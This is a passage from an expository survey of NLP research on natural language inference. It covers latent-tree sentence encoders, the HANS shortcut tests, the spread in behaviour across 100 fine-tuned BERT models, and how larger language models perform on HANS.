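For "the cat sat down", suppose q · h is 2 for "the cat", 0 for "cat sat" and 1 for "sat down". The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. During training, the encoder draws one pair at random with these probabilities, and during testing it takes the most probable pair. The combined vector replaces its two parts, and the process repeats until one vector is left.

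The "ST" in ST-Gumbel stands for "straight-through", a training method in which the encoder builds the sentence vector from the one pair it drew but calculates the weight updates as if it had used a smooth mixture of all the pairs. The updates are approximate, but training is fast and works well. ST-Gumbel reached 86.0% on SNLI, close to the best sentence encoder of the time.

Choi and colleagues justified using SNLI with the second step of the argument from accuracy, that a model "should encode semantics of sentences accurately" to predict the label. They conjectured that the learned trees help encode sentences more efficiently than grammatical trees do, and they described some examples as "visually plausible", such as a tree that divided a sentence at the relative pronoun "which". Yogatama and colleagues found sensible groups of words such as "a boy", but also odd ones such as "playing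 frisbee in" and "outside a". A few examples can't settle whether an encoder has learned a grammar, because even random merging sometimes produces a sensible group.

### Accuracy under different trees

Williams and colleagues rebuilt both encoders, along with several others for comparison, in one codebase so that they differed mainly in the source of the trees. They trained each encoder five times, with different settings and random starting weights, and reported the test accuracy of the run that did best on the development set. For the MultiNLI column, they trained on both corpora together.

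| Encoder | Source of its trees | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-Gumbel | learned from NLI labels | 83.3 | 69.5 |
| RL-SPINN | learned from NLI labels | 81.7 | 67.3 |
| SPINN | learned from parser trees | 81.9 | 66.9 |
| SPINN-NC, a simpler SPINN | learned from parser trees | 81.6 | 68.1 |
| Tree-LSTM | Stanford Parser | 81.9 | 68.2 |
| Tree-LSTM | balanced | 81.9 | 68.2 |
| Tree-LSTM | random | 81.6 | 68.0 |
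| LSTM | none | 82.6 | 69.1 |

A balanced tree repeatedly splits a sentence in half, whatever its words are. Encoders given balanced trees were exactly as accurate on both corpora as those given the parser's trees, and random trees lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The plain LSTM beat every encoder that used or imitated the parser's trees, so SPINN's earlier lead over an LSTM disappeared once both had the same code and tuning.

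ST-Gumbel's lead of 0.4 points over the LSTM on MultiNLI is within sampling error. Its lead over SPINN-NC looks more reliable. The two encoders combine vectors in the same way and differ only in how they learn to parse. Over five runs, ST-Gumbel averaged 69.1% on the development set and SPINN-NC averaged 67.7%, each with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Williams and colleagues took this as a sign that the learned trees help, whether or not they resemble grammatical parses.

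That conclusion depends on the "leaf" network used by the tree encoders in the table. This GRU runs over the sentence in both directions before any merging starts, so each word's vector already reflects its context. Without it, ST-Gumbel's best run reached 68.1% on the development set, below SPINN-NC's average of 68.7%, and one very poor run pulled ST-Gumbel's average down to 63.5%.

The leaf network may also mask some of the benefit of grammatical trees. Without it, the Tree-LSTM scored 67.6% on MultiNLI with the parser's trees, 66.5% with balanced ones and 66.2% with random ones. A gap of about a point between single runs is weak evidence, but it is in the direction a linguist would expect.

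### Measuring how well two trees match

Researchers compare two trees by listing their constituents. Precision P is the share of the encoder's constituents that also occur in the reference tree, and recall R is the share of the reference tree's constituents that the encoder found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Any binary tree over N words has N − 1 constituents, so for two binary trees P, R and F1 are all equal. Suppose that the reference tree for "the cat sat down" is ((the cat) (sat down)), which has three constituents: "the cat", "sat down" and the whole sentence. These are the five possible trees:

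| Tree | Constituents it shares with the reference | F1 | Probability under random merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ((the cat) (sat down)) | all three | 1.00 | 1/3 |
| (((the cat) sat) down) | "the cat", whole sentence | 0.67 | 1/6 |
| (the (cat (sat down))) | "sat down", whole sentence | 0.67 | 1/6 |
| ((the (cat sat)) down) | whole sentence | 0.33 | 1/6 |
| (the ((cat sat) down)) | whole sentence | 0.33 | 1/6 |

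The last column assumes that a program keeps merging two neighbours at random. The matching tree is twice as likely as any other because the program can build it in two ways, starting with either pair. The average F1 of such a program is

1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × (0.67 + 0.67 + 0.33 + 0.33) = 0.67.

An encoder that always branches left would also score 0.67 on this sentence, which is no better than chance. Chance agreement is much lower in longer sentences, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without the score of random trees on the same text.

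Williams and colleagues took reference trees from the Wall Street Journal section of the Penn Treebank, which linguists parsed by hand, and from the Stanford Parser's output for MultiNLI's development set. They also compared the trees that different runs of the same encoder gave to the same sentences. Depth in the table is the average number of merges between a word and the top of the tree.

| Trees | F1, Penn Treebank | F1, Stanford Parser | F1 between runs | Depth |
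|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINN-NC | 54.3 | 70.5 | 73.2 | 6.1 |
| ST-Gumbel | 19.0 | 23.7 | 49.9 | 4.1 |
| RL-SPINN | 13.2 | 18.8 | 92.7 | 8.6 |
| Random | 21.3 | 27.0 | 32.6 | 4.4 |
| Balanced | 21.3 | 21.3 | 100.0 | 3.9 |

SPINN-NC scored 54.3, so an encoder trained on NLI sentences can parse news text well above chance if it has seen parser trees. The change of genre therefore can't explain why ST-Gumbel and RL-SPINN score below the random trees. ST-Gumbel found 18.8% of the treebank's noun phrases and 9.9% of its prepositional phrases, while random trees contained 22.3% and 16.0%.

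Two runs of ST-Gumbel shared only half their constituents, although their accuracies typically differed by less than a point. Encoders can therefore reach nearly the same MultiNLI score while grouping the words of the same sentence quite differently. The low overlap is also evidence against the idea that ST-Gumbel had discovered a grammar better suited to inference than the linguists' grammar. Williams and colleagues point out that if it had, separate runs should have arrived at roughly the same grammar.

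The agreement between RL-SPINN's runs was trivial, because its trees were mostly left-branching, with an F1 of 95.0 against strictly left-branching trees. An encoder can produce such trees by choosing "reduce" whenever the stack holds two items, regardless of the words, and it then works much like an ordinary LSTM. The original RL-SPINN's trees may also have been mostly left-branching. Yogatama and colleagues reported that its trees had an F1 of 41.7 against the Stanford Parser's on SNLI, while left-branching trees scored 41.4. Williams and colleagues could tune their version to produce trees like the original's, but when they tuned it only for accuracy, they got left-branching ones.

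Encoders can reach similar MultiNLI accuracy with very different parse trees. SPINN and RL-SPINN have the same architecture and scored 66.9% and 67.3%, but SPINN's parses had an F1 of 53.4 against the Penn Treebank, compared with 13.2 for RL-SPINN.

### Habits of ST-Gumbel

The trees from different ST-Gumbel runs agreed with each other more than random trees do, so they were not purely random. Williams and colleagues found three regularities behind this agreement.

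ST-Gumbel's trees were almost as shallow as balanced ones. The model gave almost no probability to merges that would make a tree needlessly deep and spread the rest fairly evenly over the other options. The deeper a word is in the tree, the more times the Tree-LSTM processes its information before it reaches the classifier. In a 16-word sentence, a balanced tree passes every word through four merges, while a left-branching tree passes the first word through fifteen. Shallow trees may therefore make it easier to learn a composition function that preserves information about the words. Shallowness can't fully explain ST-Gumbel's accuracy, though, because balanced trees are even shallower and scored 1.3 points lower on MultiNLI.

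ST-Gumbel also tended to merge words at the start and end of a sentence. It joined the first two words in 77.4% of sentences, compared with about 50% for random and balanced trees and 27.7% for SPINN. This gives a sensible constituent when a sentence opens with "The dog" but not when it opens with "Kings frequently". It joined the last two tokens about as often, which nearly always produced a meaningless constituent because the last token is usually a full stop.

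The most grammatical-looking pattern in ST-Gumbel's trees was joining negation words such as "not" and "no" to the next word. This happened about 67% of the time, compared with 34% in random trees and 50% in balanced ones. The grouping is correct when the negation applies only to that word, but in "not at all" it produces "not at", which has no clear meaning. Because negation words are a cue to the contradiction label in both corpora, handling them in a fixed way could improve the score even if it often misrepresents what the negation applies to.

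Elsewhere ST-Gumbel was inconsistent, especially with articles, prepositions and adverbs. In a sentence containing "we briefly discussed the Nazi angle", it formed the groups "we briefly" and "discussed the". Under semantic theories that build a sentence's meaning from its constituents, this tree would make "briefly" modify "we" instead of "discussed".

### Trees with no grammar in them

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, tested the value of grammar more systematically. They trained encoders with five kinds of tree on ten tasks, one of which was SNLI, and averaged five runs of each. Three of the kinds were trivial: balanced, left-branching and right-branching, which combines the words starting from the end of the sentence. These are the SNLI accuracies, with and without a bidirectional LSTM as the leaf network:

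| Trees | With leaf network | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| Balanced | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| Left-branching | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| Right-branching | 82.8 | 81.0 |
| ST-Gumbel | 82.9 | 80.4 |
| None (bidirectional LSTM) | 82.8 | – |

One objection to the earlier experiment is that the leaf network may already encode how the words relate, leaving the tree above it with nothing to add. The results in the right-hand column, obtained without the leaf network, partly address this objection. The parser's trees were still no better than left-branching ones, and only 0.3 points better than the worst of the trivial trees. Williams and colleagues' single runs on MultiNLI hinted at an advantage for grammatical trees. There is no similar hint in these results, although structure may matter more for MultiNLI's longer sentences.

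Tree shape did matter on other tasks. When Shi and colleagues trained the encoders to reconstruct a sentence from its vector, right-branching trees scored 80.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original text, against 76.0 for balanced trees and 72.9 for the parser's. Right-branching trees keep the first words of the sentence close to the final vector, and the decoder produces those words first. They also varied the depth of randomly generated trees on three tasks, and shallower trees generally did better. A tree's usefulness thus depended on its depth and on which words it placed near the top, neither of which requires the tree to follow the sentence's grammar.

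Shi and colleagues do not conclude that parse trees are useless, and they cite work by Terra Blevins and others which found that recurrent networks learn some syntax from ordinary tasks without ever receiving a tree. If so, an explicit tree may add little to what the network already represents. ST-Gumbel's strange trees may likewise not show how much grammar the encoder represents. A tree specifies the order in which an encoder combines vectors, and those vectors can contain grammatical information that the tree doesn't show. For example, an LSTM that follows a left-branching order can still keep track of a sentence's subject, even though left-branching trees match English grammar poorly.

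### Why grammatical trees did not help

These results have at least three possible explanations: the task does not require grammar, the encoders cannot use it, or the test cannot detect its benefits.

Grammar matters for inference. Whether "the dog bit the man" entails "the man bit something" depends on who did the biting. But the usual test of inference may not require grammar. An encoder from Bowman and colleagues that just added up word vectors scored 75.3% on SNLI, so only a limited part of any score can depend on how the words combine.

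Suppose that the grammatical structure affects the answer in 2% of test pairs, and that an encoder with the right trees gets 90% of those pairs right while one with random trees gets 60%. The difference in overall accuracy is

0.02 × (90 − 60) = 0.6 points,

which is smaller than the standard deviation of ST-Gumbel's accuracy from run to run. The 2% is only an illustration, but Dasgupta and colleagues' retrained InferSent is a real case of this kind: it handled comparisons far better than the original, with almost the same SNLI score.

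Williams and colleagues concluded that correct syntax has little value for guiding composition, at least for the Tree-LSTM on the NLI task. They allowed that the encoders might be at fault, and called for better composition functions and better ways to search for trees. The search was certainly a problem. According to Wu, RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel both did worse than a plain LSTM on ListOps, a dataset of nested arithmetic expressions (such as the largest of 2, 9 and the smallest of 4 and 7) that is easy to solve with the correct tree and hard without it. In 2019, Serhii Havrylov and colleagues nearly solved ListOps by improving RL-SPINN's training. Their changes made the updates less noisy and kept the parser and the composition function from adapting too closely to each other. Poor search explains why an encoder fails to find grammatical trees, but not why the Tree-LSTM gained so little when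 researchers supplied them.

There is some evidence that using trees differently can help. *Learning Latent Trees with Stochastic Perturbations and Differentiable Dynamic Programming* (Corro and Titov, 2019) describes an encoder that learns dependency trees, which link each word directly to the word it depends on, and passes information along the links with a graph network. The paper reports a 4.9% improvement on MultiNLI over a baseline that ignored structure, and its further tests indicate that requiring the links to form a proper tree was important. But a higher score does not show whether the learned links are grammatical, and ST-Gumbel is a reason not to assume that they are.

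The explanation based on the test fits the widest range of results. It accounts for the failure of both supplied parser trees and learned ones, and it is compatible with some weakness in the Tree-LSTM. Williams and colleagues still expected the best grammar for a task like NLI to share features with linguists' grammars, because the evidence for units such as the noun phrase is so strong. They had no "fully satisfying explanation" for how ST-Gumbel does so well without those features.

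### Learning trees from words instead of labels

Later encoders improved on some of these points, but NLI labels remained a poor source of grammar. In *Latent Tree Learning with Differentiable Parsers*, Maillard and Clark (2018) trained a new shift-reduce encoder that achieved competitive accuracy. Its trees were neither trivial nor as inconsistent as those of earlier models, but Wu's survey reports that they did not resemble the Stanford Parser's either.

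Encoders that learn by predicting or reconstructing words have produced trees much closer to conventional grammar. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (2026) describes several such methods. Some derive trees from a language model, some from an encoder that reconstructs each word from its context, and others learn explicit grammar rules that make the training sentences probable. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (Kemal and Lieck, 2026) reports that DIORA, one of the reconstruction methods, averages an F1 of 55.7 on Wall Street Journal text. That is close to the score of SPINN-NC, which learned from a parser's trees.

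Wu considers it an open question why these objectives work better. One likely reason is that an NLI label conveys little information. Picking one of the 742,900 possible trees for a 14-word sentence takes up to 19.5 bits, while an NLI label supplies at most 1.585 bits for a pair of sentences. Because a grammar applies to every sentence, a million labels could in principle be enough to identify one, but only if the labels depended on it. Predicting words gives an encoder a training signal at every position, and grammar always affects which words can come next.

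Even so, success at such a task does not guarantee good trees. Kemal and Lieck trained an encoder to compress short sentences from an artificial grammar into one vector and then rebuild them. Across runs that differed only in the random seed, the share of grammatically valid parses ranged from 1% to 100%, and the runs that parsed best were poor at rebuilding the sentences. They got reliable results only by combining the trees from many runs and training a new model on them. That model parsed 93% of new sentences validly, but unlike the models it learned from, it did not group its word vectors by grammatical category. Models with similar parsing ability can therefore differ in their internal organisation.

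### A graph in place of the sentence

Another way to study structure is to impose it. In Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, the model that picks the label never receives the sentences. One language model splits each sentence into simple statements, and another turns every statement into triplets that use a fixed list of 28 relations. "Two young girls are playing soccer in a park" becomes a list that includes "girl HasProperty young" and "play AtLocation park". A small language model then reads the two lists, together with some related facts from a database of general knowledge, and picks a label. The team compared it with the same small model trained on the original text. On SNLI and the three rounds of ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to mislead strong models, the accuracies were as follows:

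| Test set | Text | Graphs | Cost of using graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.6 | 89.7 | 1.9 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 70.4 | 56.5 | 13.9 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 57.2 | 46.2 | 11.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 9.0 |

The triplets discard much of the meaning. "Since 1953" and "in 1953" come out the same, no relation expresses "taller than" or "at least three", and the format can't mark a statement as merely believed or possibly true. Captions seldom contain such expressions, so the loss hardly affects SNLI accuracy. Boufouss and colleagues describe the 1.9 points as an upper bound and about the size of the variation between runs. A representation can therefore lack tense, comparison and belief and still score close to 90%. Cues in the hypothesis also remain after the conversion, since a triplet about someone sleeping still contains the word "sleep".

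The graph model is a sentence-pair model, so it doesn't test separate sentence vectors. But it avoids the problem that the tree encoders raised, because its designers know what information reaches the classifier and don't have to infer it from accuracy. They can trace a wrong answer to a missing or mistaken triplet, although they can't see how the small language model uses the triplets.

It is less certain how much of the loss on ANLI comes from the graphs themselves. Adding about 600,000 training pairs from other datasets raised accuracy on ANLI by only 0.6 points on average, so Boufouss and colleagues concluded that the triplets, not a shortage of data, cause the gap. However, more training data would not repair faulty triplets, which ANLI's long premises make more common. The program that splits sentences got stuck in repetitive loops on 7% of ANLI's sentences, and the cleaning step that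 removes the loops can also delete facts. The team proposes next to score the triplets against a hand-made reference, which would separate these errors from the limits of the 28 relations.

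## One hundred BERT models with the same MultiNLI score

Two training runs of ST-Gumbel could reach almost the same MultiNLI accuracy with quite different parse trees. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) studied the same kind of variation on a larger scale by fine-tuning BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training pairs. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not entail the second. Researchers later found corresponding differences inside the models.

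### Three shortcuts based on shared words

The pairs with swapped nouns come from HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. HANS targets three shortcuts for answering "entailment" without working out what the sentences mean.

| Shortcut | What the premise supposedly entails | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
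|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete constituent of its parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

InferSent had learned something like the lexical overlap shortcut from SNLI, and training on MultiNLI encourages all three shortcuts. MultiNLI's training set has 2,158 entailed pairs that fit the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 pairs that contradict it, so answering "entailment" for all of them is right 89% of the time. For the other two shortcuts the figure is about 95%. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care", and a model can get those right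 with a separate rule about negation, without giving up the shortcut.

These counts also explain why MultiNLI accuracy can't reveal the shortcut. The 261 pairs are 0.07% of the training set. At the same rate, the 9,815 pairs of the matched development set would include about seven such pairs, and a model that got all seven wrong would lose only 0.07 percentage points. It could lose more if it also applies the shortcut to pairs that share most but not all of their words.

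McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS from ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five for pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise and five where it does not. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. Every noun is a plausible subject or object for the verbs, so a model can't reject a hypothesis because it is absurd. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so researchers count "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. A model that always used the shortcuts would score 100% on the entailed half and 0% on the other half.

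### Four models and their training data

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen trained DAM (which ignores word order), ESIM, SPINN and BERT on MultiNLI. All four did well on the entailed pairs but got less than 10% of the non-entailed pairs right in most categories. BERT scored 84.1% on MultiNLI but got every pair with swapped subject and object wrong.

SPINN was the only sentence encoder of the four and had the lowest MultiNLI score, 67.0% compared with 77.3% for ESIM. Yet it did better than ESIM on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen credit its parse trees, which don't group words like "the actor danced" into a unit when they cross a constituent boundary. Grammatical trees may change how a model draws inferences without raising its MultiNLI score. But SPINN also did worse than the others on the entailed constituent pairs, so part of its advantage came from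 answering "entailment" less often.

Crowd workers find HANS hard, even though its sentences are short. They averaged 76% on it, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study, while three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. Some templates produce sentences that readers often misparse at first. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so the shortcuts do not explain their mistakes.

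A BERT model that scores 0% on swapped nouns may still be able to tell a subject from an object. Yoav Goldberg had found that the same pretrained BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen think it unlikely that fine-tuning erased this ability, and suggest that MultiNLI gave BERT too little evidence of how to use it for inference. When they added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, while its MultiNLI accuracy barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

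Part of what BERT learned was specific to the templates, as with the comparison sentences added to InferSent's training data. When none of the passives in the added pairs entailed the hypothesis, BERT got 0% of the test passives that did entail it right.

Giving a model the roles explicitly does not necessarily help either. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes models that receive graphs of who did what to whom instead of sentences. These models favoured the entailment label even more than models trained on text, possibly because the graphs of two sentences with swapped nouns also overlap almost completely.

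### A hundred training runs

All 100 models in the later experiment started from the same pretrained BERT and went through MultiNLI's training set three times. On the matched development set, any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of pairs on average. That is far more than their accuracy requires. Two models that are each right 84% of the time, with unrelated errors spread evenly over the wrong labels, would agree on only

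0.84² + 0.16²/2 = 0.72, or 72% of pairs.

All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all were wrong on 526. Some of the 526 probably have the wrong official label. For example, one pair is labeled entailment, but its hypothesis attributes a figure to a report that the premise never mentions. On another of the 526, the models seem to have used the lexical overlap shortcut on MultiNLI itself. In the premise, a man called Ca'daan leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, and the hypothesis swaps the two animals' names.

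The models differed much more on HANS, mainly on the pairs where the lexical overlap shortcut fails. The accuracies below are in per cent:

| Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
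| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Each row has 1,000 pairs, so sampling error is at most 1.6 points and cannot account for the spread. The models were more uniformly poor on the non-entailed subsequence pairs, where overall scores ranged from 1% to 14%, and on the non-entailed constituent pairs, where they ranged from 3% to 24%.

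The last row shows that even the best of the 100 models had learned something narrower than a general rule for who does what to whom. One model got 66% of the swapped-noun examples right, but a model that knew the general rule would also recognize that the managers did the helping in the passive sentence, and no model got more than 4% of the passive examples right.

The spread also makes a single training run weak evidence about an architecture. The BERT model in the first HANS experiment scored 0% on swapped nouns, but another team following the same procedure could have got 66% and drawn a different conclusion about BERT. With a standard deviation of 17 points, the difference between single runs of two equally variable architectures has a standard error of 17 × √2, or 24 points. Reducing that to five points takes about 23 runs of each. Runs still vary this way in recent work. *UNMASK* (2026)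 reports three ordinary BERT runs that averaged 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

McCoy, Min and Linzen suspect that MultiNLI has many solutions that do about equally well on the training objective, and that small chance differences determine which one a model reaches. To address this, they suggest using models with stronger built-in preferences among these solutions, or training data that covers more kinds of sentences.

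### Two groups separated by a barrier

If that explanation is right, models that behave differently may also occupy different regions in the space of possible weights. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for such regions among the same 100 models.

Their method is linear interpolation, which mixes the weights of two models. If θ_A and θ_B are the complete lists of weights of models A and B, then

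θ_α = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

is a new model. It is identical to B when α is 0 and to A when α is 1, and at α = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two. Juneja and colleagues moved α from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth and measured each mixture's loss on 512 MultiNLI pairs. Loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it is low when a model gives the correct labels high probability. If the loss stays low all the way from B to A, the two models lie in the same "basin". A rise in between is a barrier.

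The height of a barrier is the most by which the loss at any point exceeds a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends:

BH(A, B) = max over α of [ L(θ_α) − ( α L(θ_A) + (1 − α) L(θ_B) ) ].

This can miss a barrier if the loss first falls and then rises. If the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.40, 0.30, 0.42, 0.30 and 0.40, the middle point is only 0.02 above the line between the ends, but 0.12 above the line between its two neighbours. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the convexity gap, which is the greatest barrier height on any segment of the path and is 0.12 in this example.

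They first compared the five models that did best on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs with the five that did worst. Models within each set of five were well connected, while paths between the sets tended to cross a barrier. They then sorted all 100 models into two groups by their convexity gaps, using only the loss on MultiNLI and no results from HANS.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
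| Number of models | 88 | 12 |
| MultiNLI accuracy, mean | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, mean | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation on those pairs | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

Researchers can thus use MultiNLI pairs to help separate models that behave differently on HANS, by measuring the loss of mixtures of the models. The models' own accuracy scores are much less informative.

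Group membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance on HANS. From the figures in the table, the variance between the groups is 0.88 × 0.12 × 20.5², or 44, and the average variance within them is 108. Most of the spread is inside the larger group. Juneja and colleagues found that members of this group near the boundary behaved a little more like the smaller group, so the division is not sharp.

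They describe models in the smaller group as treating a sentence as a bag of words and those in the larger group as sensitive to syntax, partly because the smaller group tended to do better on the non-entailed constituent pairs. They reason that a model that does not recognise clauses cannot learn a shortcut about clauses. This explanation is incomplete because the two sentences in a constituent pair also share their words, so a model that relied purely on word overlap would get those pairs wrong too.

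The two groups also differ slightly in MultiNLI score. Their means are half a point apart, which is large compared with the standard deviation of 0.2 points within each group, so one could argue that the smaller group simply contains weaker models. Juneja and colleagues reply that the groups overlap less on HANS, where the best model in the smaller group is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger group's mean, compared with 1.0 on MultiNLI. But the group means are closer together on HANS (1.9 standard deviations apart) than on MultiNLI (about 2.5). Juneja and colleagues' stronger evidence is that the models that did better on the constituent pairs tended to do worse on MultiNLI, which general quality would not explain.

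A single MultiNLI score is weak evidence of which group a model belongs to. The best model in the smaller group scored about 84.2%, well within the larger group's range.

A barrier between two sets of weights does not prove that the models represent sentences differently. Renumbering a network's units leaves its answers unchanged, but mixing the renumbered weights with the originals could still produce a barrier. Juneja and colleagues searched for such a renumbering within BERT's attention heads and found that the models' units already lined up, although their search could have missed some renumberings. They also connected models from different groups by curved paths on which the MultiNLI loss stayed nearly constant, so the barrier is only on the straight path. The plain distance between two models' weights also predicted their behaviour on HANS well, so it is unclear whether the barrier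 itself matters.

Training on MultiNLI does not always produce the two groups. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear groups and did better on the lexical overlap pairs. The clear division also disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole model. This suggests that the classifier's random starting weights, one of the two things that varied between the 100 runs, helped send models into different basins.

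### Swapping layers between models

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) located the difference within the network. BERT processes a sentence pair in twelve layers, each of which passes updated vectors to the next. The researchers took the ten models with the highest accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs and the ten with the lowest, and compared all 190 pairs of these twenty models in two ways.

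One was to join the first layers of one model directly to the remaining layers of another and measure the combination's accuracy on MultiNLI. If the second model's layers can use the vectors they receive, accuracy should stay about the same. It did when both models came from the same set of ten, wherever the join was. When they came from different sets, an early join had almost no effect on accuracy, but accuracy dropped significantly once more than 75% of the layers came from the first model. Models from different sets therefore diverge in about the last three layers.

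This method tests whether two models use the same format as well as the same information. Suppose that one model's vectors were a rotated copy of the other's. They would contain the same information, but the other model's layers could not read them. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the second method, is unaffected by rotation. It runs the same inputs through models f and g and computes

CKA = ‖C_fg‖² / ( ‖C_ff‖ × ‖C_gg‖ ).

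C_fg is a table of covariances, which measure how strongly each number in f's vectors rises and falls with each number in g's. C_ff and C_gg are the same kind of table, but compare each model with itself, and ‖C‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. If each model represented an input by a single number, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two numbers. CKA is 1 when the two models' vectors are identical or differ only by a rotation, and lower when they are less similar.

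On MultiNLI inputs, CKA did not distinguish the two sets of models in the early layers. In the late layers, models from different sets were less similar than models from the same set. (In one sentence Brown and colleagues have CKA higher between the sets, which would mean greater similarity, but their appendix describes the late layers as diverging and the two sets as forming distinct clusters.)

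The models therefore differ in their internal vectors as well as in their final classifiers, and the difference is more than a rotation. The experiment does not show that the vectors carry different information, because CKA also falls if one model stretches some directions of its vectors relative to others, which loses no information. Training a small connecting layer between the swapped parts would help to distinguish a change of format from a loss of information. Brown and colleagues trained such layers for other models in the same study but not for these.

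They conclude that the early layers of all the models compute generally useful features and that only the final layers specialize in a shortcut or in syntax. But the early layers may be similar for a simpler reason, since all the models started from the same pretrained weights and fine-tuning may have changed those layers little. "Syntax" is also too strong a word for models that reached at most 55% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

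The experiments show that models with the same architecture and training data, and nearly the same MultiNLI score, can have measurably different representations. All 100 models encode the premise and hypothesis together, so the experiments don't measure how much the separate sentence vectors of an encoder like InferSent vary from run to run.

### Larger and newer models on HANS

Larger language models do better on HANS than these versions of BERT, but size alone did not produce the improvement. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model with 530 billion parameters that scored 51.6%, about chance, with no worked examples in the prompt and 73.2% with several. The much smaller GPT-2 stayed near 50% no matter how many examples it received.

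Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, reported results on the two halves of HANS separately. They put eight MultiNLI pairs in each prompt and tested ten models on 600 HANS items. In a second version of the prompt, the model had to write out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | Entailed | Non-entailed | Non-entailed, with written reasoning |
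|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92% | 81% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72% | 91% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 64% | 58% |
| Llama 2 | 94% | 68% | 51% |
| PaLM | 98% | 60% | 55% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% | 39% | 46% |
| CodeLlama | 89% | 69% | 79% |

All of these models beat the 100 BERT models on the non-entailed half, where BERT averaged about 15% accuracy across the three shortcuts. Most were still clearly biased toward "entailment", and written reasoning usually increased that bias. GPT-4 scored lower on the non-entailed pairs than two versions of its predecessor, although one of those, text-davinci-002, answered "non-entailment" so often that it lost accuracy on the entailed half.

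SNLI accuracy is also a poor guide to these differences. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) tested five models with eight SNLI pairs in the prompt. They compared this ordinary prompt with one that gave an argument for every possible label in each example and required the model to produce such arguments before choosing a label.

| Model | SNLI, ordinary prompt | HANS, ordinary prompt | SNLI, with arguments | HANS, with arguments |
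|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.95% | 88.05% | 90.25% | 88.85% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.80% | 86.85% | 82.70% | 88.40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.15% | 73.05% | 84.00% | 85.40% |
| Phi-4 14B | 85.45% | 80.95% | 80.45% | 84.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 59.55% | 74.65% | 66.10% | 81.65% |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat DeepSeek-R1 8B by almost 28 points on SNLI but scored slightly lower on HANS. Prompting Gemini for arguments raised its HANS accuracy by 12 points and lowered its SNLI accuracy by three. Its weights were the same under both prompts, so its first HANS score depended more on how it used its abilities than on which abilities it had.

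The strongest models in the table are now several generations old, and current frontier models probably do better. HANS has been public since 2019, so its sentences may have been in the models' training data, but Madaan and colleagues found almost no effect of such exposure in six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models. HANS still separated the stronger of those models from the weaker ones.

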